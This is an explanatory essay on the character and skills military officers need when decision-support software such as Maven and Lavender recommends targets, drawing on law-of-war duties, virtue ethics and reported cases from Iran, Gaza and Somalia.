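# The character and skills military officers need when algorithms recommend targets

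## What an officer does when an algorithm proposes a target

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions, which a person then accepts or rejects. Armed forces have had such systems since the 1970s. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), the early ones used complex decision trees, whereas developers now train the software on large amounts of data, and it bases its recommendations on the patterns it finds. Most of these systems are still in development, but *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists several that armies have used in war, including Maven (United States), Gospel and Lavender (Israel) and Delta (Ukraine).

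An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets with no further human step. A decision-support system recommends targets, and a person decides whether to attack. That person is usually an officer, a member of the armed forces whose commission from the state carries the authority to command. Lawyers and diplomats have argued about autonomous weapons for more than a decade, but Dorsey and Bo (2025) observe in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that decision support has had comparatively little attention. When machines do much of the searching and sorting that headquarters staff used to do, what must officers know how to do, and what sort of people must they be?

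### From sensor data to strike

American doctrine divides the handling of a target that appears at short notice into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *SALUTE* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on military knowledge, includes both the list and its common name, the "kill chain", among its questions. The "target" step includes most of the decisions, so this section splits it into smaller steps and follows an invented case in which a surveillance drone films a truck beside a farmhouse, and the truck may be carrying rockets.

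The first step is detection. Drones, radars and radio intercepts produce more data than analysts can look at. Software merges the streams and marks whatever resembles an object of interest, in this case a truck whose size and route match those of earlier rocket launchers. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) gives the example of TITAN, a ground station that gathers and displays battlefield data. An intelligence officer decides where the sensors point and is responsible for the analysts who review the results.

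Someone then nominates the truck by putting it on a list of candidate targets. Software can draw up the list, rank it and score each entry for how well it fits the pattern. A targeting officer on the headquarters staff sends entries forward, a job that looks clerical but has serious consequences. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that the merging and analysis of intelligence often explain why a force hit one target and not another. IAPS, a policy institute, similarly argues in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the software has already shaped the options by the time a person starts to choose. If a second truck never appears on the list, officers later in the process won't consider it.

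Identification means establishing that the truck matches its description in the nomination. The software can offer an image match and a record of the truck's movements, which an analyst or intelligence officer checks against live video, an intercepted call, or a report from someone on the ground. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes a case in which a system flags an unarmed person as a threat. The system is "opaque", meaning that neither its users nor its developers can trace how it got from input to output, so nobody could have predicted this particular mistake. The human reviewing the footage still catches it by seeing that the person has no weapon, and the flag is taken no further.

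Next, a legal adviser, often a lawyer in uniform, examines whether the law permits the attack, while specialists estimate the collateral damage, meaning the harm to civilians and their property. Software can model the blast of each available munition, estimate how many people are in the farmhouse at different hours and suggest a smaller bomb or a later time. After receiving the legal advice, a commander with authority over this type of target approves the strike, refuses it or asks for more information. Software has begun to contribute to this stage too. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon prototype for joint planning, as one of a class of systems that propose whole courses of action and refine them as events change.

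A drone crew, a pilot or an artillery unit carries out the strike, and the officer in charge can still call it off if a child walks into the yard. Afterwards, analysts assess the result. Software can compare images from before and after the strike to estimate whether the truck is beyond repair, but an officer decides whether to strike again and what to report about the farmhouse. If the assessment wrongly records a farmer's truck as a destroyed launcher, that error may enter the data used for later recommendations.

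Armies use software at different stages of this sequence. Under the Israeli procedure, as described in an article in the legal journal *JUSTICE*, the army uses AI systems only to gather intelligence at an early stage. Later stages include corroboration, review by legal advisers and steps to reduce collateral damage. The article describes the rules but doesn't establish how much time and attention the later stages get in a given week of war. If the early stage shapes much of the outcome, as has been argued, AI may still have considerable influence even when it is confined to that stage.

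### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

The legal adviser at the review applies three duties from the law of armed conflict. One of them, distinction, requires attackers to target only fighters and military objects. The truck is a lawful target if it carries rockets but not if it carries melons, whatever its score.

Once a target is found lawful, the attacker must weigh the expected civilian harm against the anticipated military advantage, and must not attack if the harm would be excessive. This is the rule of proportionality, and the law gives no formula for comparing the two. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates a planning cell that must compare suppressing an air-defence network with cutting civilian fibre-optic connections, which have no common unit of measurement outside the model. In the simulation, the human and the software initially find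 a lawful balance, but it proves fragile when uncertainty is high. HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, warns in a 2025 policy note that decision-support tools may reduce this judgement to a calculation.

Precaution is the duty to do what is feasible to verify the target, choose the weapon and time that best spare civilians, and call off the attack if the facts change. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that codifies this duty gives it to those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on one. A staff officer who prepares the file on the truck therefore shares the duty before the file reaches the commander.

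### Relaying, ratifying and setting the limits

In November 2022 a group of cadets, students, philosophers and Air Force personnel met in El Paso to discuss a case in which a target-identification tool had contributed to avoidable civilian deaths. They argued for half an hour about who was most responsible: the analyst who used the tool, its developers, the senior leaders who adopted it or the operator who acted on its output. A young officer ended the debate by answering, "The commander." Kuennen (2023), who tells the story in *Developing Leaders of Character for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, agrees. The list of candidates is useful because "the officer" in debates about military AI can mean people who do very different jobs.

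A staff officer often relays a recommendation, passing it to someone else in the chain of command without deciding on it. Relaying still involves judgment. In the case of the truck, the targeting officer relays the recommendation and chooses whether to write "launcher" or "vehicle, possibly a launcher", whether to mention that the video is an hour old, and whether to send the file on now or hold it until another source confirms it.

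The commander ratifies a system's recommendation, approving it so that others can act on it. Kuennen gives three reasons for holding the commander responsible. The legal reason is that the commander wields force on behalf of the state and may be liable for subordinates' war crimes. The ethical reason is that officers belong to a profession that society trusts with its defence, much as it trusts doctors with its health. The practical reason is that AI spreads responsibility over many people, and the commander has final authority over its use. The legal reason applies narrowly, because commanders are generally liable only if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to act, which is different from making an honest mistake about a truck. The practical reason holds only to the extent that the commander has the time and information to use that authority.

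A more senior officer may never see the truck. This officer sets the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when troops may use force and against whom, and also the confidence threshold, the score above which the software's output counts as a recommendation. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 200 of the 10,000 adults in a district are fighters. With a strict threshold, the software flags 120 people, of whom 108 are fighters and 12 are not. With a loose one, it flags 400, of whom 180 are fighters and 220 are not. The officer who sets the threshold largely determines how many wrong names reach the officers below, without seeing any of the names.

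Lavender, the Israeli system that searches databases for suspected combatants, offers some real-world support for this point. Early reports held that its operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think that account is probably wrong and believe that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. They rely on a single newspaper report for this and say the controversy lies outside their study, so the question is far from settled. If they are right, commanders made the decisive judgment well before any particular name came up.

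### What official policy asks of the human

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. According to the Department of Defense's summary, these weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the people who authorise, direct or operate them must do so with care and within the law of war. Nobody has formally defined "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that American diplomats described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment varies with the situation.

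Whether the directive covers decision support depends on its definitions. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only targets that an operator has selected. Both definitions describe something that attacks, so on a plain reading the directive does not cover software that ranks trucks on a screen, unless that software is part of a weapon. Oddly, this means the policy covers a missile but not the list from which the operator picked its target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes to close this gap by treating targeting software as a weapon system in its own right, and concedes that this would require a new definition. The directive does require weapons that contain AI to follow the department's ethical principles for the technology, so the news outlet NOTUS overstates the matter a little when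 it reports, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the directive does not cover the use of AI.

The definitions above predate *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which the White House issued on 5 June 2026. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. It also calls for a curriculum that teaches national-security personnel what current AI can and cannot do. It holds commanders accountable "at every level of command", but that passage concerns surveillance, free speech and civil liberties, and does not mention choosing targets.

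Five days after the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and also require "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. To give the phrase some content, the draft would require systems to allow human supervision and intervention, and to keep records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Such a record would matter more than any general formula to an officer who wants to know why a truck is on the list. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and the association calls the Senate text's path to final passage uncertain. Allied formulas are no more exact. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care",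 according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website.

The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, is not legally binding, but it applies more widely. Its training clause, which Kahn and colleagues reproduce, covers all "military AI capabilities", so it includes decision support. Under the clause, states should train the people who use these capabilities, and those who approve their use, to understand what the systems can and cannot do. The training is meant to help them make "appropriate context-informed judgments" and resist automation bias, the habit of relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants.

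An officer could meet that standard of understanding and still approve a strike they should have refused. Kuennen therefore asks for moral as well as technical competence. He borrows a model from psychology in which ethical behaviour requires sensitivity to what is morally at stake, judgment, motivation and character. Rules can help with judgment, but they cannot make an officer notice or care about the washing on the line behind the farmhouse.

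### Virtue, moral skill and practical wisdom

The vocabulary for what rules leave out comes largely from Aristotle. A virtue is a settled trait of character, acquired by practice, that disposes a person to see, feel and act well. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) explains that people become honest by telling the truth repeatedly, at first with an honest person as a model, until they value honesty for itself and know when, how and to whom to tell the truth. Aristotle also placed each virtue between two faults. *Military Ethics and Virtues* (Olsthoorn, 2011) gives the standard example of courage, which lies between cowardice and recklessness. Courage also requires an honourable cause and the right motive, so a soldier who advances for money or glory, or because he fears punishment, is not courageous in this sense.

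Moral skill is practised know-how in recognising and handling moral demands. Vallor argues that it is necessary for virtue but not sufficient. An officer could have the skill without the virtue if they see at once that washing at a proposed target means a family is there, and know how to raise this with the commander, but do so only when an inspector is in the room. A kind-hearted lieutenant on a first tour may mean well but lack the skill to notice the washing. Because moral skill comes from practice, Vallor worries that automation could take that practice away and cause what she calls moral deskilling.

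Practical wisdom, Aristotle's *phronesis*, is the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and judge what to do. Wood and Rebera describe it as a meta-virtue that finds the middle point between excess and deficiency and decides what to do when two virtues conflict. In the sixth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes it from *technē*, or technical skill, which is the reasoned ability to make things. Technical skill aims at a product separate from the activity, while practical wisdom aims at acting well, so there is no separate product to judge it by.

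Choosing a munition, a fuse and an angle that will destroy the truck and leave the farmhouse standing takes technical skill, and software can supply much of it. Judging whether to strike at all, with that family inside and another chance likely on the open road tomorrow, takes practical wisdom. Aristotle tells the two apart by looking at deliberate errors. A gunner who misses on purpose is no worse a gunner for it, and is certainly better than one who misses by accident. Approving the wrong strike is worse when the officer does it knowingly.

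### The virtues that armies ask of officers

Armies rely on codes, orders and courts as well as character. Olsthoorn reports the usual argument for adding virtue to rules, which is that rules become less effective when nobody is watching and lack the flexibility that modern operations often require. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who studied moral development and favoured an ethics of duty, dismissed the virtue approach as a "bag of virtues". Olsthoorn himself complains that writers on military virtue tend to praise their chosen virtue rather than examine it.

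Lists of military virtues are fairly similar. Wood and Rebera list courage, loyalty, honor, discipline, integrity and respect; Vallor's list adds duty and service. Courage can be physical, meaning facing bodily danger, or moral, meaning readiness to act on one's moral judgement at the risk of disapproval or harm to one's career or standing. Olsthoorn finds that armies pay lip service to moral courage, and that their training in physical courage does little to produce moral courage. He calls loyalty a "gray virtue" because it can serve good or bad causes, and because loyalty to one's unit may conflict with loyalty to a principle such as justice. Integrity, which he treats as loyalty to one's own principles, fits awkwardly in an organisation that depends on obedience. He regards honor as a real incentive with serious drawbacks.

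Olsthoorn's main criticism is that the traditional virtues, as armies usually interpret them, chiefly benefit colleagues and the organisation and do little for the people among whom the fighting takes place. In the farmhouse case, loyal, disciplined and physically brave staff could approve the strike on the truck without any of these traits making them look again at who lives next to it. Restraint, compassion and mercy would make them look again, and Wood and Rebera note that these virtues have become more prominent in writing on the subject. Olsthoorn doubts that an institution as traditional as an army would adopt a new list of virtues in the foreseeable future. He would rather keep the old ones and widen them, so that an officer's loyalty and respect also cover the local population.

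## How much officers still decide in practice

Widening an officer's loyalty to include the family at the farmhouse does the family little good if the officer has no real say in the strike. Some critics of military AI think officers already only relay or ratify what software proposes. Armed forces answer that a commander always makes the final decision. Both may be right, because a commander can have full authority to refuse a target and still never use it when forty more are waiting and the screen doesn't show why the software picked this one.

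Formal authority therefore matters less than how many recommendations arrive, how long anyone looks at each, who can refuse one, and how often anyone does. Reporters, a casualty-monitoring group and anonymous officials have provided some of this information about American forces in Iran and Somalia and Israeli forces in Gaza.

### Maven and its operators

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to bring AI into targeting and logistics. Much of the early work was on computer vision software that picks out vehicles and people in drone footage. Palantir's Maven Smart System, the best-known product today, combines video, satellite images, radar and text on one screen for the staff who plan and order strikes. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a history of the project, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that every American combatant command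 now uses the system. These commands are the top-level headquarters that run the country's military operations.

Colonel Drew Cukor, the marine who ran the project day to day, was an intelligence officer who disliked the separation between intelligence and operations staff. According to Manson, much of his fight was to bypass the intelligence side and deliver AI directly to operations. This saves time, but it may also remove the intelligence staff's check of the software's image match.

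The Army's 18th Airborne Corps adopted the system early. In a 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Emelia Probasco reported that about 20 people there could match the output of a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. The comparison comes largely from exercises and the corps' own estimates. If it is accurate, each person now handles about a hundred times as many targets. Many of the 2,000 presumably copied coordinates from one system to another, and losing that work does no harm. Others examined images and might have noticed a washing line or another sign that civilians lived at a site. The comparison doesn't show how many of the lost jobs involved examining images.

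GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports more recent numbers from Manson, for a much larger operation. More than 179 data feeds flow into the system. It could process about 1,000 targets a day before developers added large language models, the type of software behind chatbots, and about 5,000 a day afterwards. The 5,000 is a capacity rather than a count from any particular day, and processing a target does not mean striking it. The actual staffing is not public, but one officer looking at 5,000 targets a day, working day and night, would have about 17 seconds for each. A team of 20, each working one eight-hour shift, would have just under two minutes per target.

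Manson also describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. This is one man's experience, retold by a reporter, and it leaves out whether the targets were sound and what happened after he accepted them. A lawyer and a commander may have examined each target properly before deciding, or they may have assumed he had already checked it, which would have given his clicks more influence than he realised. Only experiments can show how common his habit is.

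The US military maintains that commanders always make the final call. Manson doesn't dispute this, but she argues that the steps leading up to the call now move so fast that staff are losing the ability to verify what they pass on. A commander can therefore decide freely but base the decision on a file that nobody has checked.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States began its largest use yet of Maven after going to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, said its forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By early April the total had passed 12,000, an average of roughly 300 a day. Manson cautions that this pace need not be due to AI. But the command's leader and its spokesperson have both said that AI tools help, and that some steps that once took hours or days now take as little as seconds. Neither named Maven, but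 Manson reported that it was used and that it ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.

A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that average doesn't measure how long each decision took, because planners had drawn up and approved at least part of the list before the first missile flew, and several headquarters may have shared the approvals. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also puts the number of targets that Claude suggested on the first day at roughly 1,000. The matching figures don't establish that officers accepted every suggestion. Nothing published shows that the 1,000 suggestions and the 1,000 strikes were the same places, and journalists may have copied one figure from one story to another.

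Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, has said that the AI systems help staff get through vast amounts of information while humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. By this account, humans could refuse a target, but the account does not include how long they had to decide or how many targets they turned down.

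### Gaza: seconds and thresholds

An Israeli intelligence officer who served in the Gaza war said he spent about 20 seconds on each name marked by the Lavender system before approving a strike, mainly to make sure that the target was a man. He was one of six officers, all anonymous, whose interviews the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published in April 2024. According to these officers, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected combatants.

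According to the officers, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent of them correct. If the same rate held for all 37,000, the software had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Listening for a man's voice would catch a woman flagged by mistake but not a man with no role in Hamas, who was the more likely error because almost everyone on the list was male. More time would have helped only if the officers had used it to check something other than the target's sex.

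The Israeli military denied the account. It said that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definition. The article in *JUSTICE* describes much the same procedure. An officer could spend twenty minutes on that procedure or rush through it in twenty seconds, so the directives can't establish what happened in practice, which is what the six officers described. No outsider has had access to the records that might resolve the dispute.

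Later reporting shifted attention from the analysts to their commanders. In December 2024 the *New York Times* reported that an order issued on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. Kahn and colleagues also place the decisive choice with commanders. They present this view as a correction to the account of 20-second reviews, but the two are largely compatible. The officers who spoke to +972 said that the number of marked men rose and fell with how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative, and a longer list leaves less time to review each name.

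The order also shows how a senior officer can make part of a junior officer's decision in advance. A general limit of 20 settles part of the proportionality judgement before anyone knows where the strike will be. But the order permitted officers to risk up to 20 lives without requiring them to, so an officer could still have refused to strike a low-ranking fighter in a full apartment block. Whether any did, and what happened to them afterwards, has not been made public.

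### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon began an investigation in March and has not released its findings. The fullest public account is Bloomberg's *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which appeared in the Los Angeles Times. It relies on anonymous officials who took part in the investigation.

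The error dated from years before the war. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls divided the school from the base and the two had separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded a remark in 2019. The Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) that the analyst typed the remark into a tool with no link to the official targeting database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the database.

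The old classification then went into Maven with the other candidates, and Maven included the site among its recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists took several minutes, compared with hours for staff in earlier wars. The officials told Bloomberg that some people at Centcom had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data.

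No published evidence shows that software chose the school on its own, and the false classification did not originate in Maven. The officials allege that staff relied on the system to catch a kind of error that it was not catching, and they list overreliance on AI as one cause among several. Their account carries some weight because they have direct knowledge of the inquiry, but they are anonymous, and nobody outside the government can read the report they describe. A person familiar with the matter has since said that Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and that it has already caught some anomalies. If so, software can do the check that the staff wrongly assumed it was already doing.

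Analysts had years to correct the entry and didn't, so speed alone doesn't explain the error. An officer who called up a recent image would have seen a playground, but the last chance to do so came in the final days of February, when the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault shortened the time for settling the list.

Several people had the authority or duty to make such a check. Under American doctrine, commanders are responsible for the decision to strike, and they and their planners must distinguish military targets from civilian ones. The doctrine also includes an optional process called target vetting, in which officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a site is. One former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the opening day of a campaign. Centcom vetted targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used the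 formal process.

Specialists in civilian harm might also have asked who was in the building. The Pentagon launched a programme for such work in 2022. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended it in 2025 and also lowered the level of authorisation for lethal force. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had left the group out of the planning. Such reviews had been routine but not mandatory. Officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts about the school, but its absence resulted from decisions by people in authority and had nothing to do with an algorithm.

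In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission reached a legal conclusion without needing to resolve the role of AI. It said that the United States had breached its duty of precaution by failing to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure went beyond negligence. The mission also examined a second strike that day, which killed 22 people in the town of Lamerd. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the report is not legally binding. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility and says that it does not target civilians.

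### Somalia before and after Maven

Individual strikes can't show whether software changes how much harm officers do overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, attempts a broader comparison. It opens with a strike in Syria in 2019, during the raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a helicopter attack. It killed two men on their way home from work at an olive press, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

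The commander in this case made his own decision, during a raid, about a vehicle he would not otherwise have known was there. Software that finds more things also gives people more decisions to make, often while they are busy with something else.

Shabibi's wider comparison looks at Somalia, where American forces have fought the Islamist group al-Shabaab for many years. It compares the two years before December 2017 with the two years after, because Manson's reporting dates Maven's arrival at Baledogle, an airbase used by American special forces, to that month. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a news site's summary of the study, reports that Airwars documented 64 alleged American strikes in the earlier period and 153 in the later one. The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, and the share of strikes that reportedly harmed civilians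 rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

The counts depend on how Airwars grades its evidence. Its main estimate for Somalia includes only deaths that US forces have confirmed or for which Airwars rates the local reporting as at least fair. By this standard, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths for the whole campaign since 2007. The US military accepts 5, which would hardly be enough for a comparison.

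In the Airwars totals, civilian deaths per strike rose from 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, the later period's 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians instead of 79. So of the 54 additional deaths, roughly 35 are associated with the larger number of strikes and 19 with more deaths per strike. Only about 9 strikes harmed civilians in the earlier period and a little over 30 in the later one, so the difference in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could easily have arisen by chance.

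The rules for strikes also changed, not just the software. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which removed an earlier rule requiring near certainty before a strike (The Intercept, 2020). *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) adds that the Pentagon moved approval of strikes from the White House to lower levels of command. Strikes surged within weeks of the designation, months before Maven arrived. The "before" period therefore includes about nine months under the looser rules, which makes the comparison even less clear.

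Subtracting the additional strikes would not isolate Maven's effect either, because the system is meant partly to find more targets and may have caused some of the increase. Separating the causes would require comparing strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. These problems don't undermine Shabibi's narrower claim that no evidence shows AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. But the headline on his article for The Intercept, which set the arrival of military AI beside a rise in civilian deaths, could lead readers to conclude that AI caused the rise, and the numbers don't support that conclusion.

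The early software may not have deserved much deference. Bot Mutiny, citing Manson's book by way of The Intercept, reports that the first models detected objects in unfamiliar terrain with less than 30 per cent accuracy, and at times less than 10. These figures may not apply to Somalia, since developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. But in unfamiliar terrain, an officer would have shown poor judgment by accepting whatever such a model marked, and would have lost little by ignoring it.

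The change of rules may matter more to the officer's role than the software does. It let people further down the chain of command approve strikes that had previously needed permission from above, so officers in Somalia had more to decide after 2017 than before, at least on paper.

### Room for judgement, and what secrecy hides

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on 16 September 2026, which it had announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Witnesses warned that a human's approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The artillery targeter is a fair example, having had the power to say no but too little time or information to know when to use it. The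 same is true of the analysts in Gaza, if the six officers described their work accurately.

That description does not fit all officers. People, not software, set the limit of 20 civilians and left the civilian-harm specialists out of the planning for Iran, and both decisions had enormous consequences. The evidence suggests that judgement has moved up the chain of command, to people who set thresholds, limits and timetables in advance. A junior officer may sometimes have very little left to exercise. Somalia is a partial exception because the rules there moved authority downwards, which suggests that new technology does not automatically reduce discretion.

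Nobody outside the armed forces can measure how little officers still decide. None of the reporting includes the share of recommendations that officers refuse, and even that figure would be hard to interpret by itself. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets and officers refuse 10. They may have caught the only 10 mistakes, or there may have been 100 mistakes and they missed at least 90. To find out, someone would have to check what was really at the accepted targets. Armies could do this with their own records, starting with the log of who clicked "accept" and how long after the target appeared.

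The U.S. military now releases less information in some respects. Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia, has stopped giving reporters casualty estimates, under a policy it calls temporary. Investigators submitted their report on Minab in April 2026, and Centcom was still reviewing it months later. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers wrote to defense officials in September that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, possibly leading to faulty operations. This secrecy would also hide any officers who rechecked a recommended target and rejected it, so the lack of public examples doesn't prove that there were none.

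Members of Congress don't seem to know much more than the public does. *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran* quotes a senator who said there was "no reason to believe" that AI had any part in targeting in Iran, but that she needed to know it for a fact. Centcom had already said publicly that it was using AI tools in the war. The article is from Mehr News Agency, a semi-official Iranian outlet with its own interest in the story.

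## Whether the role reduces to passing on information

If officers rarely refuse a recommendation, an army might ask why it should train them to do more than forward one. The argument for treating them as links in a communication system has four steps:

1. The moral work of targeting consists of selecting targets and weighing the expected civilian harm against the military gain.
2. Software now does both the selecting and the weighing.
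3. An officer who relays or ratifies a recommendation adds nothing to either.
4. The post therefore requires only accuracy, speed and discipline.

The software found the truck, ranked it and estimated how many people were asleep in the farmhouse. A targeting officer copied this into a file and a commander signed it. If the argument is right, neither of them needed compassion or practical wisdom, and a careful clerk could have done both jobs. *Stop Saying "AI"* treats the same change as a danger because, while software that processes intelligence takes over some analysis, software that nominates targets may let people offload the decision about who lives and dies.

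People can use the argument to defend three different claims. The first is that the officer's role has already shrunk, which is a question of fact, and the accounts of Gaza and of the artillery targeter suggest that it has in some posts. The second is that the role should shrink, which depends largely on whether fewer people would die by mistake if officers deferred more. The third and strongest is that the role could shrink until it had no moral content. Evidence for one claim may count against another, since the accounts of Gaza suggest that the role has shrunk in some posts but give little reason to think it should.

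### What a relay can add

The Cove describes an imagined commander who has ninety seconds to approve a strike that an ally's software has recommended. The target is one of seven on a list and has a confidence score of 0.94. A staff officer could pass on the score as "0.94" or as "confirmed", but a commander who hears only "confirmed" cannot work out the risk of error. If the score is accurate, about 6 in 100 such targets are wrong. If all seven targets had the same score and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong target would be 1 − 0.94⁷, or about 35 per cent.

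The Cove proposes a spoken protocol to prevent such losses. The operator states the recommendation, the confidence score, the model that produced it and where the data came from, and the commander repeats each item before approving. A defender of the reduction argument could answer that software can read out these four items itself. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, would indeed require each recommendation to include a justification that the officer can trace to its data sources. Software can probably do much of the work of passing on information, and armies should let it.

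Software can't report what it has no record of, but a staff officer may know that rain blurred the camera or that the analysts who built the file were working from a bad translation. The Cove also suggests flagging recommendations whose data is suspect, for example because an ally supplied it or a developer has just updated the model. The flag wouldn't stop the strike, but it would require more documentation and a later review. Somebody would have to raise it, possibly in the middle of the night, knowing it would make work for the whole unit.

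*Bad, Mad, and Cooked*, Devitt's chapter on responsibility for civilian harm, includes an example in which staff come closest to merely passing on information. A language model turns incoming intelligence into recommended orders, and the staff have no means of checking the orders before sending them up the chain of command. They can still tell the commander that nobody has checked the orders. If they don't, the commander may assume that they did check them. Accurate, fast and disciplined staff could still leave this warning out, so those qualities aren't enough even here.

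### What a signature does

The drone crew may not fire on the truck until the commander approves the strike, after which they may, and normally must. Information alone can't create that permission or duty, since even a forecast that was certain to be right would leave the crew waiting for an order. Kuennen traces the American officer's power to give that order to the Appointments Clause of the Constitution. The commander's approval turns a recommendation into an act of the state, though it can't make an unlawful target lawful. The Brazilian proposal builds this step into the design, with a "human-approval gate" that any recommendation affecting weapons must pass.

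As long as states keep such a rule, the role can't be reduced to handling information. But an officer could still approve a strike without thinking about it, just as a registrar can marry a couple without judging whether they suit each other. The officer's signature would establish only who must answer for the strike. Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter from an American defence institute that gives his personal views, that requiring a human in the loop is meaningless if the human only gives procedural approval.

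### The officer who would have signed anything

One way to tell whether an officer exercised judgement is to ask what they would have done if the target had been wrong. An officer who would have approved any target was doing clerical work, whatever their title. A run of approvals doesn't show that an officer lacked judgement, because someone who approves 1,000 sound targets may have assessed each one.

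The number of recommendations an officer refuses also doesn't show whether the officer does more than pass on information. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and two officers each refuse 100. One wants to look independent and refuses at random, which blocks about 10 wrong targets and 90 sound ones. About 90 of the remaining 900 are wrong, so the error rate is still 10 per cent. The other looks for signs of civilian life and refuses 60 wrong targets and 40 sound ones, which lowers the error rate to about 4 per cent, or 40 of the remaining 900.

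The experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* show how researchers can test whether people merely pass on an AI's advice. Participants judged whether an ambiguous image contained enemies or civilians, heard an AI agent's opinion, kept or reversed their own, and then chose whether to fire a missile. The agent's opinions were random, though participants didn't know this, so anyone who changed their mind to match the agent followed advice with no information in it. The researchers didn't intend the task to reproduce real target identification, but an army could run a similar test in exercises by including targets it knows are false.

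Devitt also proposes asking officers directly, by adding questions to an established method for interviewing people about difficult decisions, such as when they felt free to apply their own considerations and when they no longer felt responsible. Officers may misremember or flatter themselves, so their answers would be most useful alongside a record of what they did.

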